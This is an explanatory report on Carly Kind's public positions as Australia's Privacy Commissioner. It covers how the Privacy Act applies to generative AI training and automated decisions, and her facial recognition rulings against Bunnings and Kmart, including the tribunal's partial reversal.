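# Carly Kind's public positions on AI regulation as Australia's Privacy Commissioner

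## Who is Carly Kind, and what can a privacy commissioner do about AI?

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who has been Australia's Privacy Commissioner since 26 February 2024. She enforces the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on how government agencies and some businesses handle information about people. Before that, she spent about five years in London as founding director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. As commissioner, she has spoken often about AI, including what companies may feed into generative models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), when shops may scan their customers' faces, and which laws Australia still lacks. Her speeches and her office's published guidance are not legally binding, though businesses can use the guidance to learn how the regulator interprets the law. A formal decision binds the company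 it names unless a tribunal or court overturns it.

### From surveillance cases to the Ada Lovelace Institute

Kind dates her interest in privacy to the years after September 2001, when she was a law student in Brisbane and governments were widening their surveillance powers in the name of counterterrorism. She also linked it to her family, telling Graham (2024), in *Communications Law Bulletin interview with Commissioner Kind*, that her grandfather fought in the French resistance and her father passed on his distrust of unaccountable state power. She started in a small Brisbane law firm, moved to the UN human rights system, and then became legal director of Privacy International, a London group that campaigns and sues over surveillance. While there, she helped bring a case against the British intelligence services that ended in an overhaul of the UK's surveillance framework, according to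 Cropp (2024), in *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*. She then worked as a consultant for almost five years before taking over the new institute in 2019.

In Kind's first year at the Ada Lovelace Institute, it had the polling company YouGov ask 4,109 adults in the UK about facial recognition, software that turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with stored ones. *Beyond face value* (2019) reports that 70% thought police should use the technology in criminal investigations, given safeguards, but only 7% thought supermarkets should use it to track shoppers' behaviour. Asked about shops tracking customers, 77% were uncomfortable, mostly because they did not trust the companies. These results apply only loosely to Bunnings and Kmart, the Australian retailers whose face scanning Kind later ruled on, because those chains were looking for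 suspected offenders rather than tracking customers, and because only about half the respondents said they knew anything about the technology.

Kind took a firmer position than the people polled. "The UK is not ready for facial recognition technology," she said in *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*, a release from the Nuffield Foundation, the charitable trust that funds the institute. She asked everyone selling or using the technology to stop voluntarily while the public debated limits and safeguards.

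The institute then commissioned Matthew Ryder QC, a barrister, to review the law on biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face templates and fingerprints) in England and Wales. Before he started, Kind said in January 2020 that reform was "both necessary and urgent", in Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*. Ryder reported in June 2022 that the legal regime was "fragmented, confused and failing to keep pace", words he repeated in the institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies*.

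His review was independent. The Ada Lovelace Institute made its policy demands in a separate report, *Countermeasures* (2022), which Madeleine Chang wrote at the end of a three-year programme. The institute's first demand was new primary legislation for biometrics, covering systems that sort people into categories as well as systems that identify them. The BBC's *New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds* reports that the institute also wanted an independent regulator with proper resources, standards of accuracy and proportionality, and a halt to mass identification in the public sector until Parliament had legislated. This was narrower than the voluntary pause of 2019, which Kind had addressed to all sellers and users, because the 2022 demand for a halt was aimed at public services.

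The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2023 report on AI as a whole, *Regulating AI in the UK*, contains 18 recommendations, the first group of which is based on the view that Britain's scattered laws and regulators left significant gaps. Kind's personal remarks that year were vaguer than the institute's position. Shortly after her appointment, she said AI needed "novel regulatory approaches" in an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometric legislation increasingly out of date, says Australia's new privacy commissioner*. She later told Cropp that she had spent her career asking for more and better regulation and had never been on the side that has to make it happen.

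### The office and the Act

Kind's new employer, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), is responsible for privacy, freedom of information and government information policy. Parliament designed it for three commissioners, but it had fewer from 2015 until the Albanese government restored the separate posts. The then Attorney-General announced the change in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments* (Dreyfus, 2023). Elizabeth Tydd, not Kind, heads the agency, having taken over in August 2024 (OAIC, 2024, *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner*). Kind told Hammond-Errey, host of the podcast *Technology and Security*, that the agency had fewer than 200 staff across privacy and freedom of information.

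The Privacy Act protects personal information, which means information or an opinion about someone who is identified or could reasonably be identified. The information need not be secret or true. An email address qualifies, and an AI system's inference about someone's health can too. The Act gives stronger protection to sensitive information, which includes health data and biometrics used for identification. An organisation normally needs consent to collect sensitive information.

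The working rules are the 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). They are short and general, and Parliament did not write them with AI in mind. Two come up constantly in Kind's work, and she summarised both for a business audience in the OAIC's *Deloitte Australian Privacy Index 2024 launch* (2024). APP 3 governs how organisations collect personal information. With some exceptions, APP 6 allows them to use and disclose that information only for the purpose for which they collected it.

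A case starts with a complaint or an investigation that the office opens itself. iTnews reported in *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* that Kind has chosen to investigate fewer individual complaints and focus on systemic harms. If she finds a breach, she can make a determination, which is a formal decision that declares the breach and can order the organisation to stop, take particular steps or pay compensation. The organisation can then ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide the matter afresh, and either side can appeal the tribunal's decision to the Federal Court on a point of law. A determination carries no fine, so to get a large penalty the OAIC has to sue in the Federal Court, where a judge sets the amount.

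The Clearview AI case shows the limits of this process. Clearview, an American company, built a face search engine from photographs it had scraped from the web. Before Kind took office, the OAIC found that the company had breached the Act and ordered it to take certain steps. Clearview challenged the determination in the tribunal but withdrew before the case ended, so the determination stands. But the company has no physical presence in Australia, and Kind told Hammond-Errey that she had to weigh the cost of pursuing it against thousands of other complaints. The office stopped pursuing the matter in August 2024.

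When Kind took office, the OAIC could ask a court for a penalty only for "serious or repeated" interference with privacy, and it had done so twice in nine years, Ilanbey (2024) reported in *Put the Brakes on AI Rollout, New Privacy Commissioner Says*. Kind has described the test as "serious and repeated", which is stricter than the law was. The OAIC brought a third case, against the health insurer Medibank, in June 2024, and that September the government proposed lower tiers of penalty.

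These powers do not give Kind general authority over AI. She cannot license a model, test it for safety, or forbid it merely because it is dangerous. The Act applies to an AI system only if the system involves personal information and the Act covers the organisation responsible. As Kind acknowledged in the OAIC speech, a model built and used without personal information is outside the Act. State agencies mostly answer to state law. Most small businesses are exempt, which leaves out 95% of Australian businesses, according to the figure Kind gave in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind radio interview ABC RN Breakfast* (2024). That figure probably overstates the gap for AI, because the banks, retailers and technology companies that hold the most data are large enough for the Act to apply.

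### What she said in May 2024

Kind gave her first run of speeches and interviews as commissioner during Privacy Awareness Week, in early May 2024. On the Monday, she spoke in Sydney to privacy professionals, many of whom had colleagues eager to try AI tools on everything. Kind (2024) told them they "can't go wrong with a precautionary approach". She acknowledged that even tools that used no personal information might still be risky, particularly because they make errors. For tools that did use it, she wanted a privacy impact assessment, a written account of what a project will collect, why, and what could go wrong. She also wanted the results to reach the organisation's leaders.

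She knew that this often fails because staff whose job is to say "slow down" tend to have the same performance targets as the colleagues who want to launch. She gave an example from her years as a consultant, when she wrote a data protection policy for the UN refugee agency in West Africa. Citing law and standards did not persuade people who felt that protecting refugees came first. She persuaded them by showing the danger to refugees if, for instance, the agency shared a biometric register with a government hunting for people who had fled it.

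For businesses, this was only advice. Kind explained the next day in Brisbane that federal agencies already had to assess projects with high privacy risks, but that the government had agreed only in principle to extend this duty to companies (Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland, *Privacy Awareness Week 2024 Launch*, 2024).

She was blunter in the newspapers. "I'm frustrated there's a sense of urgency for deployment," she told Ilanbey, adding that it took away time to think about how existing laws apply. On the Brisbane panel she called the urgency "a bit overinflated", because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, and reminded the audience that the law still applies to technology. She could be wrong about how fast organisations will adopt AI, but the Privacy Act binds them regardless. If adoption is faster than she expected, the case for assessing tools before deploying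 them gets stronger, and the job gets harder for her office of fewer than 200 people.

On the panel, Kind also explained how she weighs a particular use. Even if a supermarket's facial recognition caught shoplifters perfectly, she would ask whether a security guard could do the job with less intrusion, and how important the aim is. Her office was investigating Bunnings and Kmart at the time.

In Sydney, Kind also advised transparency, which she thought mattered most for technologies that can themselves obscure what is happening. She expected watermarks on AI-generated content to become commonplace, and backed proposals that would let people ask how an organisation had reached a largely automated decision about them. By the end of the year she had better evidence of the problem, from a study of Australia's leading brands by the consulting firm Deloitte. Kind said in the OAIC speech that 72%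 of the brands mentioned using AI, automated decisions or similar technology in their annual reports, but only 4% explained in their privacy policies which decisions about customers they made that way.

Kind's practical advice rests on an argument about power, which she set out most fully in a speech in Brisbane. Privacy is a right on which other rights depend, and "at its core it is about power", according to the speech's prepared text, Kind (2024). Information about us is part of who we are and affects what we can do with our lives, so people gain power by controlling their own information, and others gain power over them by getting access to it. For a long time the main worry was the state, and Kind began her career working on that concern, but the worry later extended to companies. She cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that acquired people's data to influence an American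 election, and the breaches at Medibank and the telecoms company Optus, from which Australians learned how much data those firms had been keeping.

Kind acknowledged that generative tools can spread power by disrupting industries that a few players have dominated. But the large technology companies already control much of the infrastructure, computing capacity, data and expertise that AI needs. Later in 2024 she described to Hammond-Errey how personal information helps them stay ahead. A platform gathers it through one product, uses it to steer people towards its other products, and ends up with the data to build the large models that everybody else's products will run on.

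Privacy law deals directly with one of the four resources on that list, data. On ABC radio, Kind called it "one lever". As evidence that it can have an effect, she said that Meta had offered a paid subscription in Europe after privacy regulators attacked the way it obtained consent, according to the OAIC transcript. A few months later she was gloomier about the same European law, the General Data Protection Regulation. She told Hammond-Errey that it may have entrenched the biggest companies, because they have the lawyers to go exactly as far as the rules require, while smaller firms over-comply out of caution. If she is right, stronger privacy law could add to the concentration of power that she wants it to reduce. Part of her answer is a differently designed rule that would require companies to handle data fairly and reasonably, whatever their customers had clicked on.

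The rest of Kind's answer is to work with other regulators. She said in Sydney that privacy "may be the starting point", but that Europe's experience was that privacy regulators have to work closely with competition authorities and others. She joked that to someone with a hammer everything looks like a nail. In Australia, the OAIC works with the competition, communications and online safety regulators through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum. By the time of the podcast, the forum had produced working papers on algorithms and large language models, and its members' staff ran joint working groups. The members had not yet brought an enforcement case together, and Kind told Hammond-Errey that this was the next ambition.

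## What does she say privacy law already requires of generative AI?

Kind argues that the Privacy Act already covers generative AI whenever the people who build or use it handle personal information. In October 2024, the OAIC published two guides on how the Act applies to AI, one for organisations that train generative models and one for organisations that buy AI products. In the OAIC's release, *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, Kind said the guides "should remove any doubt about how Australia's existing privacy law applies to AI". She also asked for the law to go further by adding a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably.

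### What the two guides ask for

The first guide, the OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*, covers more companies than its title suggests. The OAIC counts anyone who builds, trains or adapts a model as a developer. That includes a company that fine-tunes a model it has bought by training it a little further on a small set of its own data. Foreign companies have to comply too if they carry on business in Australia.

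Many developers get their training data by scraping, or automatically copying material from websites. The OAIC warns them not to assume they may use data just because they can access it. APP 3 requires them to collect information by fair means, and scraping can be unfair because people rarely know it is happening. Whether it is unfair depends largely on how sensitive the information is, what the model is for, and whether people posted the information themselves.

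The rule is stricter for photographs clear enough to suggest someone's race or a medical condition, because those are sensitive information. A website's failure to block scrapers does not count as consent. Without consent or an exception, the developer has to delete the pictures from the dataset. If the OAIC enforced this strictly, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully train an image model on the open web.

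The timing of a developer's checks also matters, because a company that checks only after training may have no good way to undo the harm. In *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI*, a post she wrote as an OAIC director, Otorepec warned that "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a finished model) did not yet look like a robust solution.

The Act also covers a model's output. If a chatbot invents a claim about a real, identifiable person, that claim is personal information too, and APP 10 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. The OAIC expects developers to do more for a tool that summarises insurance claims for assessors than for one that writes songs.

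The second guide is for everyone else, including office managers choosing a chatbot subscription. Kind said in the release that "AI products should not be used simply because they are available." *The crossroads of AI and privacy compliance*, a summary by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, lists the guide's main points. A business should get consent before using sensitive information in AI unless an exception applies, mention AI in its privacy policies and notices, take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, and confirm that it reasonably needs the personal information it uses.

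In May 2025 she went further, warning in an interview with the law firm Clayton Utz (2025) that a business using a tool trained and hosted elsewhere might be said to have used the personal information that went into making the tool's output. That would be broad liability, since an AI company's customers usually cannot inspect the training data. Kind presented this as a risk and did not say that her office would pursue businesses on this basis. She also expected complaints to be a poor guide to the problem, and the OAIC was considering asking organisations directly how they used AI.

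### Training as a second purpose

APP 6 is the main obstacle for a company that already holds the data it wants to train on. One example would be a retailer that wants to build a customer-service chatbot from ten years of customer messages. The OAIC's training guide covers a similar case, in which a bank gives old customer queries to a developer.

The retailer should first ask whether it needs the personal information. The messages contain names, addresses and order details, and a chatbot can probably learn to explain a returns policy without them. If the retailer removes enough that nobody in the messages is reasonably identifiable, the remaining text is no longer personal information. However, the OAIC treats de-identification as a secondary use of the original messages, so the retailer needs a justification for that too.

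If the personal details stay in, the next step is to identify the primary purpose, which is the specific activity the retailer collected the messages for. Here, that was answering customers' questions. Using the messages to train a chatbot is a secondary purpose, which APP 6 allows only if the customers consent or an exception applies.

Consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to give it. In the OAIC's view, a customer who once accepted the retailer's privacy policy has not consented to AI training. It may also be hard to inform customers adequately, because training a model is complicated and most have no reason to know how it works.

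Without consent, the retailer would probably turn to the exception for reasonable expectations, which has two conditions:

- A reasonable and properly informed customer would expect the retailer to use the messages for training.
- Training is related to the primary purpose. For sensitive information, such as a customer's mention of an illness, it has to be directly related.

The retailer has a decent case on the second condition because the chatbot would also answer customers' questions. Its case would be much weaker if it planned to sell the model to other companies. The first condition is harder to meet. The OAIC looks particularly at what people expected when the company collected their information, and someone who complained about a late parcel in 2016 probably did not expect to help train a language model. Rewriting the privacy policy now will generally not change that.

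When a company cannot clearly meet both conditions, the OAIC tells it to seek consent, offer an opt-out, or both. The bank in the OAIC's example tells current and former customers what it plans to do with their queries and lets them opt out. It also updates its privacy policy and agrees with the developer on filters to keep personal information out of the chatbot's answers. The retailer could take the same steps.

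This is more lenient than the rest of the guide, where the OAIC says that developers should generally not treat a failure to object as consent, and that a notice alone will seldom change what people expected. So it is unclear why a notice with an opt-out satisfies APP 6 for customers who never open the email. According to Clayton Utz, Kind has said that an opt-out can in theory amount to consent, even for sensitive information, if the consent is truly informed, specific and voluntary. A retailer emailing ten years' worth of customers would struggle to show that most of them had given such consent.

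Two more of the guide's examples show how much the circumstances of collection matter. In one, a social media company that has collected posts since 2010 changes its privacy policy in 2024 and uses all the posts to train a model to license to others. The OAIC would not permit this where the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and users would not have expected it. In the other, a chatbot company displays a clear sentence above the text box explaining that it uses conversations for retraining, so its users probably expect that use.

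Australian developers also can't argue, as their European competitors can try to, that a "legitimate interest" lets them process personal data without consent. European law allows this for some data if the interest outweighs the effect on people. Otorepec noted that the Privacy Act has no such ground, and no exception for improving one's business.

### I-MED and the use of patient scans

The best-known application of these rules concerned I-MED, a medical imaging company whose patients' scans were used to train a diagnostic AI model. The OAIC made inquiries and closed the matter in 2025 without finding a breach. In a keynote on 4 May 2026, published by the OAIC, Kind said I-MED had de-identified the data against recognised benchmarks well enough that further investigation was not warranted.

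Although Kind called this an investigation in the keynote, her office had made only preliminary inquiries to see whether an investigation was justified, she wrote when the OAIC published its report on the case. It had not compelled I-MED to produce documents, she wrote. She offered the case as an example of good governance and of planning for privacy at the start of a project, but said it "should not be taken as an endorsement of I-MED's acts or practices", or as an assurance that the company complied with the APPs more broadly.

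Critics objected that nobody had asked the patients. Legally, de-identification partly answers this objection, because the Act does not require consent to train on data that is no longer personal information. But the OAIC says de-identifying scans is itself a secondary use of health information. Unless patients consent or another exception applies, that use has to be directly related to the reason for taking the scans, and patients have to expect it. Kind's explanation in the keynote addressed how well I-MED had de-identified the data, but not whether patients would have expected the company to do so.

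This is also in some tension with Kind's comments on consent in the same speech, where she took public opinion on AI training to express "a desire for control and agency". Good de-identification protects patients from exposure, but it gives them no say in whether a company builds a product from their scans. Other holders of medical records could reasonably conclude from the I-MED case that they can proceed without asking patients, as long as they de-identify the records carefully. That would carry some risk, since Otorepec warned that people are increasingly able to re-identify such data.

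### AI scribes and the unfinished investigations

Kind's other medical example in the keynote was the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and writes the notes. A clinic using one collects new health information about an identifiable patient, so de-identifying old records does not help, and the clinic normally needs the patient's consent. Small clinics cannot rely on the small business exemption, because the Act covers health service providers whatever their turnover.

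The OAIC had met scribe companies, the regulators of medicines and health practitioners, and the college that represents general practitioners (GPs). Kind had addressed the college's ethics committee the week before. The OAIC was also talking to civil society groups worried about poor consent procedures in GP practices and about privacy policies that did not mention scribes. Kind announced no enforcement action over scribes, but she used them to argue against an interim proposal from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. She thought the proposal might allow GPs to use the software without even telling patients.

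She was closer to acting on model training. Her office had spent two years examining AI companies, as well as organisations that wanted to reuse personal information they already held. Some investigations were still open, and she said they were likely to lead to determinations or other regulatory action later in 2026. News outlets do not appear to have reported any determination on AI training by early December.

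Kind expected these decisions to explain how her office interprets terms such as "purpose", "use" and "disclosure". The retailer example depends entirely on those terms. Her 2024 claim that the guides should remove any doubt therefore looks too strong, at least for training. The guides set out the regulator's view, but companies still had no determination showing how she would apply it to contested facts.

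### What the surveys show about trust

Kind often supports her reading of the law with opinion surveys. These have some legal relevance, since APP 6 turns partly on what people would reasonably expect, though what people want and what they expect can differ. The numbers come from separate surveys and separate questions:

| Result | Survey | What respondents said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% | Consumer survey for the competition regulator, 2025 | Companies should seek consent before using their data to train AI models |
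| 93% | OAIC community attitudes survey, 2026 | It is not fair and reasonable for organisations to use personal information to train AI models and products such as chatbots |
| 4% | OAIC community attitudes survey, 2026 | They trust AI companies |

In the keynote, Kind said the rise from 83% to 93% showed that concern had intensified. The figures cannot show this, because the questions, as she described them, were different. Someone could easily believe that companies should ask first and also that training is fair once they have asked. The wording of the later question also matches the "fair and reasonable" test that Kind wants Parliament to adopt, so the result is useful to her as an argument for reform, but it says less about the present law. (A different 93% in the same survey, which Cyber Daily reported, is the share of Australians who think protecting their personal information is important.)

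The 4% figure comes from Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls*, which also reports that only 3% trusted social media companies. But 92% said data collection could be acceptable under conditions such as a clear purpose, consent, or the ability to opt out. Although that question was about data in general, the answers suggest that many of the 93% might accept AI training if companies asked them.

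Kind also uses the surveys to answer an economic objection. According to Kind, large technology companies told the Productivity Commission in 2025 that enforcing strong privacy laws might threaten their ability to develop AI tools that would make Australia more productive. She replied that AI will not deliver those gains unless the public trusts it. She agreed that the gains could be real. The OAIC's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks*, which she signed with the regulators of Korea, Ireland, France and the UK, also describes AI as both an immense opportunity and a risk to rights.

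Her reply has some support. According to Digital Watch, 68% of Australians said they would be more likely to use digital services that need personal information if they knew it was handled fairly and responsibly. But people may not act as they say they would, and Kind herself has explained why. She told Clayton Utz that people "don't really have a choice" about signing up for many digital services, because taking part in modern life requires them. If so, people may keep using AI products they distrust, and the companies can get the productivity gains anyway. Her case for privacy as a right does not depend on the economics, and it seems to me the stronger argument.

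### Disclosing automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations have a new duty under APP 1 to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to the law firm article HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, it applies when three conditions hold together:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
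2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the program uses, what kinds of decisions it makes alone, and what kinds it helps people make. The duty covers much more than AI, since even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as a program. Software that ranked candidates is still covered when a manager signs off on the final decision. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty also covers decisions made from 10 December using older data.

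The retailer's chatbot would probably fall outside the duty if it only answered questions about opening hours. If it decided whether customers got expensive refunds, the retailer might have to disclose this, because the Act's examples include decisions about contractual rights. The duty doesn't give customers a general right to have a human review a refused refund. According to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), the OAIC reasons that people who know about an automated decision can use their rights under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

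Kind told Clayton Utz in 2025 that she expected many organisations did not know where they were using such systems, and that the duty should push them to find out. This is consistent with Deloitte figures she cited in 2024, which showed that few leading brands explained their automated decisions. Government agencies have done little better under a similar duty in freedom of information law. MLex reported that Tydd, the head of the OAIC, said only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had disclosed it as required.

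The commentator Neely (2026) writes in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that organisations that leave the required information out of their privacy policies risk an infringement notice, with penalties of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. The OAIC can therefore punish an omission fairly easily once it knows about it, but finding one is harder because a policy that doesn't mention an automated system looks the same whether the company has no such system or has failed to disclose one.

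## When does she think facial recognition is lawful?

Kind thinks a shop can lawfully scan its customers' faces if they have all properly consented, or if scanning everyone is a necessary and proportionate response to a serious problem. In 2024 she found that Bunnings, a large hardware chain, had met neither condition, and in 2025 she found the same of Kmart, a large discount department store chain. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal accepted most of her reading of the law, but decided that Bunnings had been entitled to scan faces without consent. Kmart's case is still before the tribunal.

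### Why a scan of a few milliseconds counts

Bunnings used software that converted each face in its security camera footage into a numerical template and compared it with the templates of people on a watchlist. The software did this in the memory of a server in the store and deleted non-matching customers' data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to *Proceed with caution*, an article by the law firm Mallesons. When it found a match, it alerted an employee, who compared the footage with the stored picture by eye before anyone acted.

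Bunnings told Kind that holding someone's facial data for four milliseconds was not "collecting" it, according to MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*. If she had agreed, the rules on sensitive information would have protected only the people on the watchlist, not the far larger number who had done nothing wrong. Kind rejected the argument in a post about the decision because even a brief scan exposes people to the risk of a false match, after which a shop might throw them out or the police might contact them.

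A photograph of a face is not always sensitive information. Kind (2025) explained in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* that it becomes sensitive when a system uses it to identify people automatically. This applies even though nobody could rebuild the picture from the template.

APP 3 therefore applies to everyone who walks through the door, and the shop needs either their consent or an exception. A sign is generally not enough for consent. Kmart had a sign saying that its camera coverage "includes facial recognition technology", but Kind did not accept that people consented by walking past it. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), its current guide for retailers, says consent is more realistic for businesses whose customers book or join before they arrive.

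Most shops therefore need an exception. The Privacy Act lists seven permitted general situations, and two of them matter here:

- **Serious threat.** Getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable, and the organisation reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety.
- **Unlawful activity.** The organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and reasonably believes that collecting the information is necessary to take appropriate action.

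The facts at the time must have been strong enough to persuade a reasonable person, so a manager's sincere belief is not enough. "Necessary" means more than helpful or convenient, but less than indispensable. To decide whether a system is necessary, Kind considers how well it deals with the problem, what less intrusive alternatives there are, and whether its benefits justify the effect on everyone scanned.

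### Bunnings and repeat offenders

The OAIC began investigating Bunnings in July 2022, after the consumer group CHOICE reported on the retailer's cameras. Bunnings had used facial recognition in 62 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021, according to Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act*. Some accounts give 63, perhaps because they count a pilot store separately. The company's watchlist included people who had been violent or threatening in its stores and people involved in organised theft.

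Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, defended the system in a statement (Bunnings, 2024). He said the same group of people caused about 70% of incidents, and that staff could not enforce bans against them with thousands of people visiting every day. He also said incidents had clearly fallen in the trial stores compared with other stores, but gave no figures. In his view, the system was justified if it protected even one person from injury or trauma. That argument leaves no room for proportionality, since it would justify scanning any number of people.

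Kind accepted that Bunnings meant well. She told retailers at the Retail Risk conference that she had watched confronting footage while reviewing the evidence. But she thought the facial recognition system could help with only a relatively small number of incidents. She said it was no use when an attacker wore a balaclava or was already aggressive on entering. The OAIC published the speech, which Bird & Bird's *Face value* dates to 28 February 2025.

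On the other two tests, she called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" in the OAIC's announcement of her decision. It may have been efficient and cheap, but it interfered with the privacy of everyone who came in. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom did not know about it. She also found that Bunnings had not properly notified customers, had left required information out of its privacy policy, and lacked adequate internal practices.

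Kind and Bunnings were partly counting different things, because a watchlist can miss most offenders and still catch the few who cause most of the harm. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports that Bunnings later told the tribunal that 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses. Kind's balaclava example shows that the system had gaps, but not how much harm Bunnings prevented by recognising other offenders.

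Her public advice on consent was also inconsistent. In her post on the Bunnings decision, Kind told retailers that even if they found the technology necessary and proportionate, they would still need to ensure customers could give informed consent. That left out the exceptions for organisations that do not have consent. She stated the rule correctly in her later post on Kmart.

### Kmart and refund fraud

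Kmart used facial recognition to catch people claiming refunds for things they had never bought. It started in one store in June 2020, added 27 more in the second half of 2021, and stopped in July 2022, four days after the OAIC opened an investigation.

Kmart's system kept much more information about ordinary shoppers than Bunnings' did. It took five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter, and turned the best ones into templates. It then compared the person at the counter with everyone who had recently entered that store, and with a watchlist shared between the 28 stores. If a refund request looked suspicious, for instance because the customer had no receipt, staff could pull up the footage of that customer arriving. The published decision blacks out what staff were looking for, but it was presumably whether the customer had carried the item in from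 outside. The method required Kmart to store every visitor's face for a time, and the decision also blacks out how long.

Kmart relied on the unlawful activity exception and argued that facial recognition was the only practical way to manage refund fraud. Kind accepted that refund fraud was unlawful, that Kmart had reason to suspect it, and that the manager who sponsored the trial genuinely believed the system was necessary. She still had to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

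Kind first had to decide what "appropriate action" Kmart was taking. Kmart's description included checking whether the customer was on the watchlist. She thought this was circular, because if using a particular method counts as the action, the information that method needs will always be necessary. She defined the action more broadly, as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns, which let her consider other ways of doing it.

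Kind found the system only partly suitable. Kmart had described five fraud techniques, some of which the system could not address, and had warned of further limits in its staff guides. The value of the fraud the system prevented was small compared with Kmart's estimate of the total, though outsiders cannot check this because the published version omits both figures. Kind also compared the savings with Kmart's annual revenue of $9.2 billion. That comparison is less informative, because fraud can be worth tackling even if it costs a big retailer a tiny share of its revenue. As she acknowledged, the results were available only after the trial, so they are weak evidence of what a manager could reasonably have believed at the start.

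On alternatives, Kmart argued that another method should count only if it was equally effective. Kind disagreed, because shops usually combine several security measures. She suggested that Kmart could have:

- moved the returns counter to the entrance, so that customers could not pick something off a shelf and then "return" it;
- put radio tags on its stock;
- hired more loss-prevention staff; or
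- required a receipt and photo identification.

Kmart started requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024. According to iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*, its parent company, Wesfarmers, which also owns Bunnings, said that threatening incidents related to refunds then rose by 85% by March 2025, compared with 28% for other threatening incidents. These are the company's own percentages, without the underlying numbers, but they suggest that protecting shoppers' privacy may have exposed staff to more threats. Kind responded that refusing a refund can cause a confrontation whatever method staff use, and that with a better-placed counter they would have to refuse fewer refunds.

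Kmart also had little evidence that it had considered alternatives before it began. Under Wesfarmers' standards, it was supposed to weigh them, but Kmart's compliance checklists recorded that the previous loss-prevention team "did not hand over any assessments". Kind had no evidence that anyone had done a privacy impact assessment either.

Finally, she thought it disproportionate to scan tens or hundreds of thousands of people to catch a much smaller number. She ordered Kmart to apologise, explain publicly how the system had worked, and keep the data for a year before destroying it.

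### "Not a ban"

Kind has repeatedly denied that she banned facial recognition. When her office published the Kmart decision, she wrote that it would be "incorrect" to read the two rulings as an effective ban, because the Privacy Act is technology-neutral and she would judge each use on its facts. She said she would ask, for instance, whether the place is one people have to visit in daily life, such as a supermarket or pharmacy, and whether the business was using the technology only because it was cheaper than staff. This position is more permissive than the voluntary halt she called for in 2019.

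At Retail Risk, Kind said Bunnings' use of the technology might have been defensible with consent. She also asked retailers to consider whether they should use a technology even when the law allows it, and cited a survey in which only 3% of Australians thought it fair and reasonable for retailers to require their biometric information.

She was right that the law did not ban facial recognition, but this offered walk-in shops little encouragement. In the same speech she listed problems with consent that her office had not yet solved, such as how to exclude children, who lack the capacity to consent. That problem may have no solution in an ordinary shop, because the system would have to collect a child's information by scanning their face before it could tell they were a child. The clearest lawful uses were in other settings. South Australian law, for example, requires venues licensed for more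 than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to keep out barred gamblers.

### What the tribunal overturned

The tribunal decided the Bunnings case on 4 February 2026 (*Bunnings Group Limited and Privacy Commissioner* [2026] ARTA 130). It set aside Kind's finding that Bunnings had broken APP 3 by collecting sensitive information without consent, and held that both exceptions applied.

The tribunal upheld her other main findings. Bunnings had not told customers clearly enough about the scanning, had an inadequate privacy policy, and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, the OAIC said on the day of the ruling. The tribunal also agreed that Bunnings had collected sensitive information about everyone it scanned, including the people whose data it deleted within milliseconds.

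The tribunal used Kind's three tests too, but came to different conclusions:

| Test | Kind, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitability | The system could address relatively few incidents | It could recognise only a small proportion of offenders, but staff avoided serious incidents by removing them early, and felt safer |
| Alternatives | This was the most intrusive option | No other security measure could identify repeat offenders in the same way |
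| Proportionality | Covertly scanning everyone outweighed the benefits | The violence was severe, and fast deletion and good security limited the effect on privacy |

Much of the difference came from how the tribunal saw Bunnings' stores. They are large and have several entrances, and customers can drive into them. The shelves hold axes and drills that an offender could use as weapons. The manager of the Box Hill store in Melbourne described threatening or abusive behaviour every two or three days on average. The tribunal also accepted that staff checks dealt adequately with the risk of false matches.

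Kind and the tribunal also differed on the law. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Kind used the three tests in the Bunnings case to decide whether the scanning *was* necessary, while the tribunal used them to decide whether Bunnings *reasonably believed* it was. The tribunal's version gives retailers some room to be wrong. Kind had already adopted that version in her Kmart decision six months earlier, so the difference should be less of a problem for her in that case.

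The tribunal's reasoning on alternatives could cause her more trouble. It found that less intrusive measures "could not achieve the same outcome in terms of dealing with repeat offenders". This is close to the equal-effectiveness test that Kind refused to apply to Kmart. It also comes close to the circular reasoning she objected to, because once the aim is to pick out known individuals among thousands of visitors, facial recognition will nearly always be the most effective option. Yet the OAIC tells retailers that an alternative need not be equally effective, and cites the same paragraph of the ruling to support its approach.

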